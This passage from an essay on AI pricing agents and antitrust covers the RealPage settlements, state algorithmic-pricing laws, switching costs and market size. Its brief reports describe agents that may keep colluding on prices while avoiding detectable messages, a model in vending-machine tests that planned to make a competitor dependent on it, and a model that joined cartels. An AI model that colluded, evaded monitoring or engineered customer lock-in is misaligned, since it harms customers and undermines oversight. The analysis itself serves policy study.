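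Stricter policing of messages could also lead agents to stop sending them. An agent that avoids only what it expects to be caught doing could stop emailing rivals but keep matching their high prices. The policing would then remove the evidence of collusion without lowering prices.

### The RealPage cases

Shared pricing software falls between an explicit cartel and silent price-matching. RealPage, a Texas company, sold landlords a program that recommended rents using confidential data from competing landlords. WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active* reports that North Carolina's attorney general alleged that landlords used the program to price about a third of one- and two-bedroom flats in three of the state's metropolitan areas. A tenant there who refused a rent increase could easily find that the next flat's landlord used the same software.

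Lawyers compare such arrangements to a wheel, in which the software company is the hub, its contracts with landlords are the spokes, and an agreement among the landlords would be the rim. Courts condemn price-fixing by competitors outright but weigh the harms and benefits of an ordinary supply contract, so a case often depends on whether the competitors agreed with each other. In December 2024 a Seattle court let renters pursue a price-fixing claim over similar software from Yardi. Courts dismissed two cases about hotel software, mainly because the plaintiffs had not alleged an agreement among the hotels.

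RealPage settled with the federal government in November 2025, and a judge approved the deal the following May, according to Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. The Justice Department required these changes, among others:

- When it recommends rents, the software may not use competitors' confidential data.
- RealPage may train its models only on confidential data that is at least a year old.
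- It has to remove or redesign features that limited rent cuts or aligned competitors' prices.
- A court-appointed monitor checks that it complies.

Newsday reported that RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing. Renters recovered money through class actions against RealPage and about 50 large landlords. In October 2026 a court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated in December 2024 that rent-setting algorithms had cost American renters $3.8 billion in 2023. That estimate is rough and also covers other companies' software, but even if the true figure was half as large, the settlements returned less than a fifth of that one year's loss.

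The federal terms would not affect two independent agents that read each other's advertised prices. Keppo and colleagues think their results support restricting data sharing, because collusion weakened when one agent had less data. But the data they withheld was competitors' past prices, which online shops usually have to display.

### State laws on pricing algorithms

Several states have passed laws of their own. Greenberg Traurig's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire* and Baker McKenzie (2026) describe the main ones.

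| State | What it prohibits | In force |
|---|---|---|
| California | Using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or coercing others to adopt its prices | January 2026 |
| Connecticut | Using software that analyses competitors' confidential data to advise landlords on rents or vacancies | January 2026 |
| New York | Using software that performs a "coordinating function" in setting rents | December 2025 |
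| New Jersey | Algorithmic coordination of rents | From July 2027 |

Only California's law covers every industry. It treats an algorithm as "common" if at least two people use it and it relies on competitor data, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *California’s Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing*. Two shops that give the same language model each other's posted prices could arguably meet that definition, but they would break the law only if they had conspired or one had coerced the other. An early draft would have banned algorithms that use competitors' confidential data, even without proof of a conspiracy, but legislators removed that ban (Morgan Lewis, 2025).

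The law does make it easier to start a lawsuit. Paul, Weiss explains that a plaintiff in California only has to describe facts that make a conspiracy plausible, while a federal plaintiff must also offer facts that tend to rule out independent decisions. The difference matters for AI agents because the messages that would prove an agreement are usually in the defendants' logs, and a plaintiff can demand those logs only if the case survives its first stage.

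### When leaving costs too much

Customers may stay with a bad seller even if better ones exist. A small shop that uses an outside agent to order its stock may have given the agent years of sales records, supplier contacts and passwords. Suppose moving to another agent would take $600 worth of staff time. If the shop's discount factor is 0.95 a month, a permanent overcharge of x dollars a month costs it x/0.05 in present value. The shop will therefore tolerate an overcharge of up to $30 a month, which has a present value of $600.

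Switching costs make reputation a weaker restraint because a seller loses less when customers find out that it cheats. If 95 of the laptop firm's 100 monthly buyers would find it too expensive to leave, exposure would reduce its honest profit only from $2,000 to $1,900. Cheating would then pay even if exposure were certain. Bad reviews still warn new customers, but they don't help those who already depend on the seller.

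Competition for new customers can return some of this money. If sellers know that a dependent shop will later bring in an extra $30 a month, they can offer up to $600 in discounts to win it. The shop then loses little overall if it foresees the overcharge and several sellers compete at the start. Neither condition protects it from a seller that later does something worse than overcharge.

Agents could make it easier or harder for customers to leave. A shopping agent can help them leave by comparing offers, filling in forms and cancelling old contracts, and some banks worry about losing customers' savings this way. But an agent seeking revenue has a reason to make leaving harder. In the vending-machine tests, Fable 5 planned to make a competitor dependent on it by becoming its wholesaler. Such a plan can look like good service at first, because the usual way to make a customer dependent is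 to offer convenience at a low price.

RealPage's data may have had a similar effect on the landlords who used its software. The Justice Department (2025) accused the company of monopolising the market as well as helping landlords coordinate prices. It alleged that RealPage had collected so much confidential data through its licences that other software firms could compete only by making similar agreements with landlords. A landlord who wanted good forecasts but disliked the coordination had few alternatives.

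If a seller can also tell which customers are unlikely to leave, it can overcharge them while keeping prices low for everyone else. Since November 2025, New York has required businesses to disclose when an algorithm uses a customer's personal data to set a price. Since October 2026, Maryland has barred large food retailers and delivery services from using such data to charge a particular customer more for most groceries, with exceptions for loyalty schemes and some other discounts. Neither law makes it easier for customers to leave.

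### How size changes each check

There is little research yet on how concentrated the market for commercial agents is, but more is known about the market for the models behind them. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in late 2025 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supplied about 88% of the language-model use that businesses paid for through programming interfaces. Thousands of competing shops can run the same model, so this share does not mean that three companies control prices. But mixing different kinds of software weakened collusion in the experiments by Keppo and colleagues, and a market that relies on a few similar models has less of that protection. One advantage of concentration among developers is that a single update can improve many sellers at once. Every firm that adopts Opus 5.5, for example, gets a model that rejected the cartels Opus 5 had joined.

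A large operator can pay a fine that would close a small one, but even a billion-dollar retailer, if it wants profit, will avoid a $1 million penalty for misconduct that earns it less than that. However, the gain from misconduct grows with the number of customers, while many fines have a fixed maximum. The Council of Economic Advisers put the average cost of algorithmic pricing at $70 a month for each affected flat. A landlord with 50,000 such flats would gain $3.5 million a month, and New York's maximum fine of $1 million for a business would equal less than nine days of that gain. A landlord with ten flats would gain $700 a month and could lose the whole business to the same fine.

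Penalties that grow with turnover or with the number of victims avoid this problem. Large firms are also worth suing, but they can often limit their losses by settling. Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States* reports that LivCor, which belongs to one of the world's largest investment firms, agreed to pay nine states a total of $7 million. *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals* (Koenig, 2026) reports that a judge ruled in July that five attorneys general could still seek fines and court orders in the RealPage litigation, but could not claim damages for residents because the private settlements barred those claims.

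Size has mixed effects on reputation as well. A famous brand has more future sales to protect than an unknown shop, and newspapers report its misconduct. But the model in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* assumes that buyers question a trusted seller less and that such a seller reaches more of them. If both assumptions are right, a trusted seller's false claim does more harm, and complaints are less likely to reveal it. The paper does not measure either effect, and a large seller's many customers may still complain enough to attract attention.

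Platform rules are harder to enforce against a large seller, because the platform depends on the revenue it brings in. If a marketplace takes 10% of sales and bans a seller with $50 million in annual sales, it risks losing $5 million a year in fees, plus its fees on whatever those buyers would have spent with other sellers. It loses almost nothing by banning the laptop firm. A company that sells on its own marketplace, as Amazon does, is also responsible for enforcing the rules against itself.

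A spending limit is a poorer measure of an agent's power when the agent is a large buyer. An agent that buys 40% of a wholesaler's stock can demand better terms by threatening to take its orders elsewhere. If the threat works, the agent spends less, so no spending cap would stop it. The threat may be lawful hard bargaining, but the wholesaler is in the same position as a customer who cannot leave.

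Regulators and journalists watch large companies far more closely than small ones. ProPublica investigated RealPage in October 2022, renters began suing within weeks, and the federal government sued in August 2024. All these cases were civil, although the Justice Department had considered criminal charges, according to A&O Shearman. Civil cases deter managers less than criminal ones would, because shareholders pay a corporate fine, as Glad pointed out, but only the person convicted serves a prison sentence. Two small shops whose agents have stopped undercutting each other are unlikely to attract a reporter, and their customers will see only two similar prices.
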